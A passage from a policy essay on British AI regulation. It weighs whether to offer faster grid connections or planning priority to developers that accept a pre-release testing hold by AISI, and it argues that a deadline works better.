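Faster access to electricity and planning permission for data centres would be a more ambitious offer. The United States tried a version of this in January 2025, when Joe Biden ordered agencies to offer federal sites for large data centres to developers that accepted security conditions. Donald Trump revoked the order that July. In Britain, ministers could give priority in the AI growth zones to companies that agreed to wait for AISI's results. Getting a grid connection a year earlier could be worth far more to a developer than the £16 million it might lose in a hold.

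British ministers already trade lighter rules for closer supervision. In February, giving evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Narayan pointed to the AI Growth Lab, a planned scheme for trying out AI products under relaxed rules. He was explaining why fixed regulation might suit AI badly, so his remarks are evidence that he likes supervised flexibility, but not that he would accept a hold in exchange for it.

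Linking a hold to data centres has practical problems as well. The company that builds the data centre often doesn't develop the model, and a developer that serves Britain from Virginia doesn't need a British site. Ministers would also become more reluctant to order a hold against a company whose investment they had just secured. A deadline avoids most of these problems. The government would have to pay some extra testers, whereas promising one developer a grid connection pushes someone else back in the queue.
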